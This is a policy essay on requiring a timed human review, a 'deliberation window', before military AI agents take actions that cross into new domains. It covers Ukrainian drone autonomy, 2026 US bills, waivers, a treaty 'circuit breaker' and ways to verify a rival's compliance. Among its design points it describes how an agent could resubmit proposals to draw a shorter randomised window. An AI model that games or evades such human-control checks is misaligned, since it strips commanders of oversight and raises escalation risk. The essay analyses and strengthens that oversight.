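The best evidence for acting without a review comes from air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys Russian drones without a person approving each interception. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass drone attack could cost more lives than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. A deliberation window at domain boundaries would not interfere with these interceptions, because commanders have already authorised them.

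The volume of targets is a problem for attacks as well. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and people still validate the targets. That is an average of one every 50 seconds, so a 25-minute review of each would keep about 30 reviewers busy around the clock. But most of these targets are presumably on battlefields where Ukraine is already fighting, so a rule limited to domain crossings would apply to far fewer.

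Both sides also use autonomy to get past jamming. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual arrangement, in which an operator chooses the target and software stays locked on to it if jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds. By the Ukrainian defence ministry's own count, successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026. A rule requiring a working link until impact would have prevented many of these strikes. But the operator chooses the target before the link fails, and a deliberation window could come before that choice.

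Some drones also choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Others fly without a radio link to their operators, so nobody can call them back. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six such drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One selected a target, probably the propane tanks, but missed and exploded beside an apartment building, killing three civilians.

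In another case, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member, on 7 May. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports a theory within the Latvian military that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because jamming had confused them. If that is right, software meant to keep an attack going directed it at a country outside the war. A review before launch would not have caught an error that arose in flight. An agent that loses its link should therefore continue to the approved target or abort, and never pick a new target outside its orders.

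### The debate in Britain and NATO

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He said this was consistent with existing policy. It could be if someone specified when the human could be removed, but Carns spoke only of exceptional circumstances.

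The Ministry of Defence is also building a Digital Targeting Web, which Parliament's science and technology office, POST, describes as connected systems for making and carrying out targeting decisions faster. Tollast and colleagues quote slides from a March 2026 industry event, including the principle "automation by default, human by exception" and a statement that assurance, legalities, ethics and security must "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". They reply that safeguards slow a process by adding steps. That is true of any single attack, but a check that prevents a strike on a decoy can save time and ammunition later.

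They also expect that in a large war, with hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level and even junior commanders will have to make most decisions. Some will provoke escalation, intentionally or not. This strengthens the case for treating domain crossings separately, since a junior officer can reasonably decide to shell an artillery battery but is unlikely to know who depends on a satellite.

The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept up the investment. On 24 August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) warns that rapid spending could undermine security without measures such as mandatory testing and openness about how forces use the systems.

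NATO's leaders have stressed both speed and control. In November 2026, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the alliance's transformation command, said allies would certainly lose the war if they slowed everything down, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. He was discussing how quickly allies adopt new technology, not how quickly a weapon acts. The same month, Secretary General Mark Rutte emphasised human control over AI-assisted decisions.

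*Роботи с морал*, a Vesti.bg article citing the Guardian, reports that former British intelligence chief David Omand expects faster warfare to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". He would build moral rules into the weapons to compensate. Most of this debate concerns who selects targets in a fight already under way, but a force could let machines select every tank to be attacked and still require them to wait before attacking a satellite.

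### A missile at 25 kilometres

The danger of a delay depends on the threat. In a hypothetical example with figures chosen for simple arithmetic, a missile flies straight at a frigate at 300 metres a second, and the ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away. The missile will arrive about 83 seconds later. A five-second delay lets it come 1.5 kilometres closer.

Losing 6% of the distance matters because the ship needs time for several attempts at interception. Suppose the ship takes ten seconds to confirm the missile's track, its interceptors average 900 metres a second, and it needs five seconds after each attempt to check whether the interceptor hit. Suppose also that it cannot intercept anything closer than three kilometres, and that each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success.

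| Delay | Missile's distance at first launch | Possible attempts | Chance the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 km | 4 | 0.8% |
| 5 seconds, before the first launch only | 20.5 km | 4 | 0.8% |
| 5 seconds, before every launch | 20.5 km | 3 | 2.7% |
| 30 seconds, before the first launch only | 13 km | 3 | 2.7% |
| 60 seconds, before the first launch only | 4 km | 1 | 30% |

One five-second pause does no harm in this example, but pausing before every launch more than triples the risk. More or faster missiles would increase the risk further. If 20 missiles arrived together and one person spent five seconds on each, the reviews would take 100 seconds, longer than the missiles' flight. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second would arrive in 28 seconds and would come 4.5 kilometres closer during a five-second delay.

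Active protection systems on armoured vehicles cannot wait for even a short pause. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second. That is barely enough time for a person to notice a light and press a button, so requiring human approval would make the system useless. Americans for Responsible Innovation excludes these systems from its five-second rule for the same reason.

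### Separating interception from retaliation

A designer can avoid most of the harm to defence by applying the deliberation window to attacks on the network supporting a missile, but not to interception of the missile itself. The frigate can then shoot at an incoming missile immediately, but if its agent proposes a cyberattack on the radar that guides the battery, or jamming of the satellite that supplies its targeting data, that action must wait until the window ends. An interception has to happen within seconds, and its effects usually end when the wreckage falls into the sea. An attack on the network can usually wait longer, and may affect people who had nothing to do with the launch.

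Some research on escalation supports drawing the line by target and effect. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that escalation depends more on effects on the ground than on whether a system uses AI. In its work on nuclear use, the choice of target, physical damage and casualties mattered most. These conclusions come from interviews, a workshop and scenarios, so they reflect expert judgement rather than how states have acted in war.

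The exemption should describe the target in physical terms, because an agent could call almost any attack defensive. It could cover action against objects in flight towards the defended force, including jamming a missile's seeker, but would not cover action against the launcher, radar or satellite supporting the missile. An exempt action may still cross a domain boundary. For example, a ship that intercepts a ballistic missile in space could be acting in a domain outside the captain's orders. The interception should still go ahead without a deliberation window because waiting could be fatal, even though the debris might endanger satellites.

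Navies already accept this sort of automatic defence. Watts told a UK parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that British forces have used air defences within set control parameters for decades, including Phalanx guns on Royal Navy ships. A gun's range and field of fire help to keep it within those parameters. A cyberattack has no such physical limits, so a long record of safe interceptions would not justify exempting it from a deliberation window.

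### When the frigate needs the second action to survive

The separation is harder to justify if the frigate cannot survive the next salvo without the cyberattack. Suppose the convoy's escorts have 16 interceptors left and the battery fires eight missiles at a time. If the escorts fire two interceptors at each missile, they will have none left after one salvo. Blinding the radar may then be the best defence available.

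As in the earlier examples, suppose the agent needs one minute to propose the cyberattack and the attack takes nine minutes to work. If the next salvo is due in less than ten minutes, the cyberattack can't stop it, so that salvo is no reason to skip the review. If the salvo is due in 35 minutes or more, a 25-minute window fits. Waiting out the window puts the convoy at greater risk only if the salvo is due in between 10 and 35 minutes.

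The crew should first try what their orders already allow. They could use decoys, jam the missiles' seekers, ask aircraft for cover or turn the convoy away. At 20 knots, the ships would travel about 15 kilometres in 25 minutes, which may or may not take them out of range.

If none of that is enough, a shorter emergency window could help. In the earlier estimate, a review took 13 minutes if staff had prepared a file on the radar before the convoy sailed. A 13-minute window, fixed in advance and limited to targets with such a file, would fit if the salvo were due in 23 minutes or more. An officer who is not aboard the ship should confirm that the threat is real and that the escorts have run out of interceptors.

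A salvo due in 15 minutes would still leave only five minutes for review, forcing a choice between a hurried cyberattack and the possible loss of ships. A five-minute check seems defensible for a radar that staff know serves only the missile battery, because a mistake would probably do limited harm. The full window should stay in place for a satellite that may carry orders to nuclear forces. Losing several ships would be terrible, but an opponent who fears for its nuclear forces could do far more damage. A captain under fire may find that impossible to accept, so commanders should settle the rule before the convoy sails. If the risk is too high, they should send more interceptors or choose a safer route.

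### Exemptions, waivers and their records

Even an emergency window requires some waiting, so the table compares four arrangements that let a force act sooner. Each could replace the rule in practice if nobody checked how commanders used it.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | How it could replace the rule | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Immediate defence against a known type of threat | Officers stretch "interception" to include launchers and networks | Each target's position and course, from a sensor the agent does not control |
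| Waiver | Freedom to act in a situation nobody foresaw | Commanders keep renewing it | The reason, the duration and the time between the waiver and the attack |
| Pre-authorisation | Speed during the fight and deliberation before it | Vague wording and late expiry dates cover almost any action | The exact approval used and its age at the time of the attack |
| Reversible holding action | Some protection while reviewers work | Staff call a serious attack temporary, or keep repeating it | When each effect began and ended, and who lost service |

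An exemption is easiest to check when it names both a threat and a place. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits supervised systems to select and engage targets for time-critical defence, especially of fixed installations and platforms under mass attack. An auditor can check whether missiles were approaching a base, but an exemption for "self-defence" would be much harder to check because officers could apply it to a power station hundreds of miles away.

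Each waiver should be checked against the time of the attack that followed. If a commander waives a 25-minute window as too slow and then launches the attack 40 minutes later, there was time for the review. An equipment fault could explain one such case, but repeated cases probably mean that commanders are using waivers for convenience. Carns's exceptional circumstances could also become routine, since nearly every day of a major war is exceptional by peacetime standards.

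Pre-authorisation is usually the best of the four for crossings that planners can foresee. Before the convoy sails, commanders could review the coastal radar and approve a cyberattack on it at any time in the next 48 hours if the battery has fired and the radar is still transmitting. They would then deliberate in port, with legal advisers and intelligence officers available. Delegating cyber authority in advance has similar advantages, but a general delegation can be made without anyone studying this particular radar.

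Approvals also go out of date. Cole and Wilkinson mention an allegation that a US strike on a school during the Iran war relied on old data. The enforcement point's final check before release should therefore also cover the conditions of a pre-authorisation.

The wording of an approval matters as much as its age. The Financial Times reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can search for 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. If an approval covers every category wherever the drone finds it, a later reviewer has very little left to decide.

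A holding action gives time for deliberation only if it stays within current orders. A convoy can turn away, and a cyber-defence agent can disconnect its own side's computers. Jamming a satellite for an hour should still wait for the deliberation window to end, even though the jamming is reversible, because the opponent's reaction may not be.

The Cipher Brief recommends that militaries write a short statement for each type of mission, explaining what role people play and what the force accepts in speed, survivability and escalation risk. The statement could also list which of these arrangements apply to the mission, so that auditors can compare the records with it.

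### Hiding or varying the length

If an opponent knows that the window lasts exactly 25 minutes, it can take its radar off the network after 24 minutes every time. The enforcement point could instead choose a length at random between 20 and 40 minutes, with every length equally likely. Ignoring the time the cyberattack takes to work, in one case out of five the window would then end before the radar was disconnected. To be safe, the opponent would have to disconnect the radar within 20 minutes, which would leave it less time to guide missiles. But the average wait would rise from 25 minutes to 30.

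If window lengths are randomised, the shortest must still leave enough time for a proper review. The length drawn should stay attached to the target, or an agent that drew 38 minutes could withdraw its proposal and resubmit it until it drew 21. Keeping a fixed length secret avoids the longer average wait that randomising adds, but an opponent who can watch how the force responds over several battles may work it out.

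Both methods make outside checks harder. A single release after 22 minutes is proof of a violation if everyone knows the window lasts 25 minutes, but it could be legitimate if the window is random. Inspectors who knew the range would expect about half the windows to last longer than 30 minutes. Five shorter windows in a row would give them some reason for suspicion, since that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the range were secret too, inspectors could conclude little even from a long log.

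A force could publish the 20-minute minimum and keep only the extra time secret. Any release before 20 minutes would then be a clear violation. To make the extra time checkable too, the enforcement point could record each random length in a sealed file at the start of the window and let inspectors open it after the operation. This would help inspectors with access to the force's computers, but a rival government would still have to trust their findings because it can't see when the agent made its proposal.

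## Putting the delay into law and international agreements

Members of the US Congress introduced at least six bills on military AI in 2026. The four that come closest to a deliberation window call for some human control over autonomous weapons, but none sets a minimum time for a person to decide. Abroad, governments agreed in November to spend two more years working on possible rules. A deliberation window would therefore need new legislation, and a rival would need some reason to believe the United States was obeying it.

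### The 2026 bills in Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". That wording largely repeats the undefined standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The defense secretary could waive the rule for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the system made no more errors than trained people doing the same job, and would have to notify Congress within five days. The comparison with people might work for recognising tanks, but it would be hard to make for a cyberattack on a coastal radar, because officers rarely face that decision and nobody has documented how often they get it wrong.

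Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would ban most autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised systems for local defence. The Pentagon could field a banned weapon only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming it and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. Each request would have to describe safeguards against "flash wars" and unintended escalation.

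The bill also covers AI that supports cyber operations with likely effects outside the department's own computers. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to approve such software in writing before the department deployed it. The frigate's agent would need this approval, but the official might give it months before the convoy sailed, and the bill doesn't require separate approval for each attack. A satellite jammer could be exempt from the ban, because the exceptions include autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The secretary would still have to certify that the jammer met several safety conditions.

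Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, comes closest to a boundary rule. It would require designers to build each system so that a commander reviews the situation before the system attacks previously unauthorised targets or materially widens its area of operation. However, the bill exempts cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. The first exemption would cover the frigate's cyberattack, and the second might cover an unarmed aircraft that jammed a satellite.

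The review clause also has drafting problems. It includes illegal actions among those a commander must review first, which implies that the commander could approve them. The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, which could send every review to one admiral. The bill has no formal waiver, and the Pentagon would have to stop using a system that broke the rules. But the Pentagon's plan for fixing the system could include a justification for continued use, which officials might treat as a waiver.

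Under the HALO Act, tests "may" check that operators have enough time to exercise judgement. Of the four bills, it comes closest to regulating decision time, but the check is optional and the bill doesn't specify how much time is enough.

In the House, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in July. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Beyer said a human decision-maker would always remain in the loop when lethal force was involved. The bill's wording is looser. It allows "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so a supervisor who can stop an attack but does not have to approve it might be enough.

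For the first five years, operators would also have to verify each target with a second source. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) calls this a non-AI source, but the House bill rules out only data "exclusively generated" by AI, so an AI summary that drew on one human report could qualify. The Pentagon would have to report how far the new rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. Nobody published such figures for the cyber reviews under PPD-20, so the report would be useful even to people who oppose the bill.

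The annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy and authorises spending, has a much better chance of becoming law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's version for fiscal 2027 would require appropriate human judgement, a way for people to intervene and records of how a system selected its targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, would let AI help choose nuclear targets.

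Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the committee's phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which describes who must answer for an attack but barely addresses how long they have to think. Much of the committee's language comes from a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, which requires officials to review a system before prototyping begins. The committee also borrowed from Mark Kelly's bill in the U.S. Congress, which defines the use of force as "kinetic", meaning physical force such as bombs and bullets. If the final law kept that definition, its rules on the use of force might not cover hacking or jamming.

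| Measure | What people must do | Domains | Waiver | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Exercise judgement and supervision over lethal force | No mention | Defense secretary, for up to a year at a time | Sent to Senate committee in March |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Approve high-risk software before deployment | Includes cyber operations with outside effects | None, but Congress can authorise a named weapon | Introduced in the Senate in June |
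| HALO Act | Review new targets or a wider area | Exempts cyberspace capabilities | None | Introduced in the Senate in June |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Oversee or approve lethal use, and verify targets | No mention | None, but missile defence is exempt | Sent to House committee in July |
| Senate defence authorisation bill | Exercise judgement, with a means to intervene | None reported | None reported | Stalled before floor debate in July |

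The Senate committee advanced its defence bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed because it won 50 votes to 46 and needed 60. The House passed a different version on 22 July, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, after the two chambers agree on a common text, so the final act may differ from both versions.

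Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors, most of them Democrats, may have a better chance of passing new versions in the next Congress. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. President Trump could still veto a new bill.

### Drafting a statutory window

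If a law required only human approval, a reviewer could approve the frigate's cyberattack in two seconds. The suggested wording below adds other requirements. Its numbers are starting points for debate, and a legislature would need evidence from rehearsals before settling on them.

| Element | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | This Act applies to any action that an AI system proposes or recommends, if no current written order covers its means and target, or if its foreseeable effects fall in a domain outside that order. |
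| Minimum time | Nobody may carry out the action until at least ten minutes after the reviewer opens the proposal. The secretary shall set longer times for actions that may affect nuclear forces. |
| Reviewer | The reviewer shall have authority in the domain the action would enter and shall not belong to the unit that would carry it out. |
| Expiry default | If the window ends without approval, the system shall cancel the action. |
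| Enforcement point | The department may not spend money to field a system that can carry out the action without release by a separate component. |
| Exemption | This Act does not apply to the interception of a weapon in flight towards the defended force. |
| Waiver | The secretary, or a senior commander whom the secretary names, may waive the window for one operation for up to 72 hours, and shall notify Congress within five days. |
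| Limits on orders | An order that authorises a further domain shall name its targets and permitted effects, and shall expire within 30 days. |
| Reporting | Every three months, the secretary shall report the number of windows, approvals, rejections and waivers, and any action that failed because of the wait. |

The trigger includes recommendations because an officer could otherwise avoid the wait by copying the agent's suggestion into an order. The ten-minute minimum is shorter than the 19-minute review in the earlier example, so it would affect only the hastiest approvals. The Pentagon could set longer times for particular targets in a classified annex, so an opponent reading the law would learn only the minimum.

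The waiver is narrower than Slotkin's, which covers a whole system for a year and so would exempt the frigate's agent from every deliberation window in a short war. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June would require the Pentagon to describe both the weapon and the mission for each waiver. That would help Congress notice when commanders use waivers for routine operations.

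A president might object that Congress can't tell the commander in chief when to attack. Congress would have a stronger legal case for deciding what equipment to pay for, since the Constitution gives it control over military spending and the power to make rules for the armed forces. The draft therefore ties enforcement to money for fielding a system. Courts rarely intervene in the conduct of a war, so most of the pressure to comply would probably come from funding decisions and the quarterly reports.

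### Statute, directive or rules of engagement

A statute is the hardest of the three to remove, because repealing it normally takes votes in both chambers and the president's signature. It is also the slowest to correct. If rehearsals showed ten minutes was too short for reviewing satellite attacks, Congress might take a year or more to lengthen the delay. The Pentagon can revise a directive without Congress, and a president can order it to do so, as the White House did with Directive 3000.09 in June.

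Rules of engagement, the instructions on when forces may attack, can change within hours and can name individual targets. But a commander who wants to act faster may be able to relax them or ask for a change. They are also usually secret, so neither the public nor an opponent can rely on them.

Two of the bills differ on this choice. The AI Guardrails Act refers to the directive as it stood on 25 January 2023, so a weaker version issued later would not lower the legal standard, but a better one might conflict with it. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act refers to the directive "or any successor regulation", so the reference stays current whether the Pentagon strengthens or weakens the text.

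A deliberation window could be set out in a statute, a directive and rules of engagement. The statute would establish the window, its minimum length, the limits on waivers and the reports to Congress. The directive would set the acceptance tests and the longer times for each class of target. The rules of engagement would specify the domains and targets for each operation. A commander could use these rules to authorise every domain at the outset, so the draft requires such orders to specify their targets and to expire.

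### Brown, Gould and Hamilton's circuit breaker

An American law would slow only American forces. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a treaty that would pause AI systems on every side.

The proposed circuit breaker depends on an "escalation metric", a number that rises as a conflict grows. It might include the increase in combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons. A treaty would require every country to build the breaker into its autonomous weapons and decision-support software. If the number rose too quickly, the breaker would temporarily stop or reduce offensive action. Sensors for surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening during the pause.

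The essay does not specify who would calculate the increase that trips the breaker. Suppose the breaker trips when the number of units in a fight increases by more than 50% in an hour. Each side starts with 100 units, and both know it. Country A then adds 60 and Country B adds 50, so the true increase is 55%. A has detected 45 of B's new units and calculates an increase of 52.5%, while B has detected only 40 of A's and calculates 45%. A's weapons would pause and B's would keep firing, which would put A at a disadvantage because it had better intelligence.

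An international body could calculate one number for both sides, but it would need live data on where their forces were, and two armies at war would be very unlikely to supply it. Commercial satellite images might show tanks and ships but not a cyberattack, which even its victim might not notice for weeks.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that an aggressor could achieve its main aims while staying below the threshold. In the example, a fight that grew by 49% an hour would more than triple in three hours without tripping the breaker. They suggest designing the measure to detect subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. A second limit, on growth over a whole day, would stop this steady increase. Letting defenders respond is harder, because both governments would probably claim to be defending themselves.

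An aggressor could also trip the breaker on purpose. If it seized an island in 40 minutes and then sent in enough extra units to start the pause, the breaker would stop the counterattack while the aggressor's troops dug in. The three authors accept that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats and think this is acceptable if it prevents a wider war. A government losing territory may disagree, particularly if the aggressor could keep it.

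Leaving the sensors on is sensible, since a force that suddenly lost them might fear an attack. But both sides could then spend the pause choosing targets, and the fighting might restart with a larger exchange than the one that led to the pause. Diplomats would have to use the time to agree on something, such as a ceasefire or a limit on where forces could move.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as evidence that countries can cooperate on arms control. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, but they could count physical objects such as tanks and shells, and Syria still used chemical weapons after joining. The essay also suggests that the Pentagon simulate escalation and test ways of stopping it, which would be easier to carry out than an international agreement. The same simulations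 could test a deliberation window that only one side had adopted.

### The incentives of two rivals

A calculation shows when a country would adopt a deliberation window without a treaty. Suppose two rivals are in a crisis, and each would lose 1,000 units in an accidental wider war. The chance of that war is 1% if both delay domain crossings, 2% if only one does and 4% if neither does. If only one side delays, the side that doesn't delay gains a military advantage *a*, and the other loses the same amount.

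With *a* = 30, the expected results are as follows. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

| | B delays | B does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | −10, −10 | −50, +10 |
| A does not delay | +10, −50 | −40, −40 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and both sides end up at −40 although they would prefer −10. A treaty could help if each side could detect cheating and respond to it.

But the advantage of speed, *a*, may be smaller than 30. If B delays, A gains by skipping the delay only if *a* is greater than the added risk of war, which is 1% of 1,000, or 10. If B does not delay, A gains by delaying only if *a* is less than the risk this removes, which is 2% of 1,000, or 20. So if *a* is below 10, each country should delay whatever its rival does, and neither needs a treaty. If *a* is between 10 and 20, each would prefer that only the other delay.

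This gives designers another reason to keep the window narrow. A rule that slowed missile defence would make *a* very large, but one that exempts interception and applies only to unauthorised domain crossings might bring it below 10. Planners would still disagree about the value of *a*, and an air force that expected to win by jamming satellites in the first hour would probably assign it a high value.

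The result also depends on how much a one-sided delay helps. Suppose it lowers the risk only from 4% to 3.5%, because the faster side is following a plan and will attack anyway. With *a* = 15, each country would then want to delay only if it expected the other to delay. Both could agree that mutual delay was best and still abandon it out of distrust. Reliable evidence that the rival was keeping its promise would help most in that situation.

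### Checking a rival's delay

That evidence is hard to get for software. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but the length of a deliberation window is a setting that someone can change in seconds. Even if inspectors found the enforcement point on a ship in order, the crew could load different software after the inspection. A government would also hesitate to show its code to a rival, who could search it for weaknesses.

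A country under attack can't tell from the attack itself whether the attacker observed the required delay, because it can't see when the agent made its proposal. It may not even know whether an agent proposed the attack, since an officer could have planned it the week before.

Logs could supply some of the missing information later. Each day, B could send A the latest check code from its log, so that inspectors who later opened the log could detect altered entries. The code would not show whether B had left an attack out of the log. A could check for omissions by listing the attacks it had suffered and asking inspectors to find each one in the log. If 10% of the attacks had skipped the window, inspectors who traced 20 at random would have an 88% chance of picking at least one that had.

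Governments might refuse even this limited check. To show that it had waited before a cyberattack, a country would have to admit to the attack, and many countries prefer to deny such operations. These inspections would be most realistic after a war, when they could still help show whether the rule had worked.

Joint exercises could come earlier, with each side inviting officers from the other to watch an enforcement point delay a simulated attack, reject a forged approval and cancel the action after a lost connection. The visitors would learn that the equipment can impose a delay, though not whether its owner would leave it on in a war. But a country that had trained its reviewers and written the delay into its exercises would find it more awkward to abandon the delay.

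Notifications work best for activities that an opponent might mistake for an attack. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, including in tests. Countries could similarly give notice before large exercises with autonomous ships or aircraft. They won't give notice of a real cyberattack, because the target would disconnect its computers.

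Hotlines fit more naturally with a deliberation window, because officials can use the delay to call the rival with questions. A reviewer worried that a satellite carries nuclear orders could also ask senior officials to tell the rival that its nuclear forces are not the target. The rival may not believe the message, or may not answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement could require each side to keep an official on duty and answer within ten minutes. This requirement would be much easier to check than a software setting, because the caller would know immediately if nobody answered.

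### Talks in Geneva and with China

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined. Its five-day review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts a two-year mandate to develop an "instrument" on these weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

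Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology "is moving faster than diplomacy", according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

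Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Activists quoted by WFTV called the mandate watered down. The mandate commits countries to working on a text, which is more than they had agreed to in over ten years of discussion, but the text may end up as voluntary guidance.

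The experts could consider a minimum delay among other measures, although their mandate concerns lethal weapons and might not extend to hacking a radar or jamming a satellite. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That would remove the veto, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons could decline to join.

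A rule on domain crossings may be more useful as an agreement between two nuclear rivals than as a treaty among 128 countries. The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover an agent that jams a satellite carrying nuclear orders, because jamming is not a decision to use a nuclear weapon. The two governments could extend it by promising that no AI system will act against the other's nuclear communications without a human review of at least an agreed length. Neither could directly verify that the other was keeping the promise, but each would have a strong reason to keep it, because it would suffer much of the harm if the other mistook its jamming for the start of a nuclear attack.
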